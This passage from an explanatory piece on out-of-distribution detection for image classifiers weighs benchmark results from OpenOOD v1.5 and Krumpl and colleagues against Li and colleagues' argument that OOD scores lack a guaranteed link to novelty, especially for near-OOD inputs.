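Comparisons on shared splits show most clearly that the detectors usually work far better than chance. In OpenOOD v1.5, nearest neighbours reached 92.96% on far-OOD data for CIFAR-10, and ASH reached 95.74% for ImageNet, so features and outputs must carry some information about whether an input is OOD. Krumpl and colleagues also tested the hardest part of the task, separating misclassified ID pictures from OOD ones. All 21 detectors did significantly better than chance on the original ResNet-50, and Krumpl and colleagues conclude that the detectors do more than spot the classifier's own mistakes.

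A score can be useful without measuring exactly what we want to know if the two usually go together, as when a smoke alarm detects particles rather than fire. Li and colleagues accept that these methods sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks, but argue that nothing guarantees this connection. It failed for the dogs, the stripes and the caption sentences. An average AUROC of 93% is little evidence of how a method handles such cases if the benchmark contains few of them.

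Their argument from Bayes' rule also applies beyond the detectors they criticise. The ratio contains p(x | OOD), so nobody can compute it without an assumption about what OOD inputs look like. A method that directly estimates whether an input comes from another distribution would need the same assumption. The most obvious such method, adding one class for all unfamiliar inputs, failed in the experiment described earlier when the test inputs did not resemble the training outliers.

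The disagreement is therefore mostly about which inputs a detector will receive. Existing scores have worked well on inputs as different from the training data as digits are from animals, and improving them is worthwhile if those are the inputs expected. They have done much worse on new classes that share nearly all their learned features with a known one. On ImageNet, the best near-OOD result in the table is 78.17%, though familiar objects in one of the two test sets also lower that figure. For near-OOD inputs, Li and colleagues recommend pretraining on many classes, which lets the network learn distinctions that its final task doesn't require. The results for DINOv2 in OpenOOD v1.5 support that advice, although even a very large pretrained network did not bring the oracle's error to zero.
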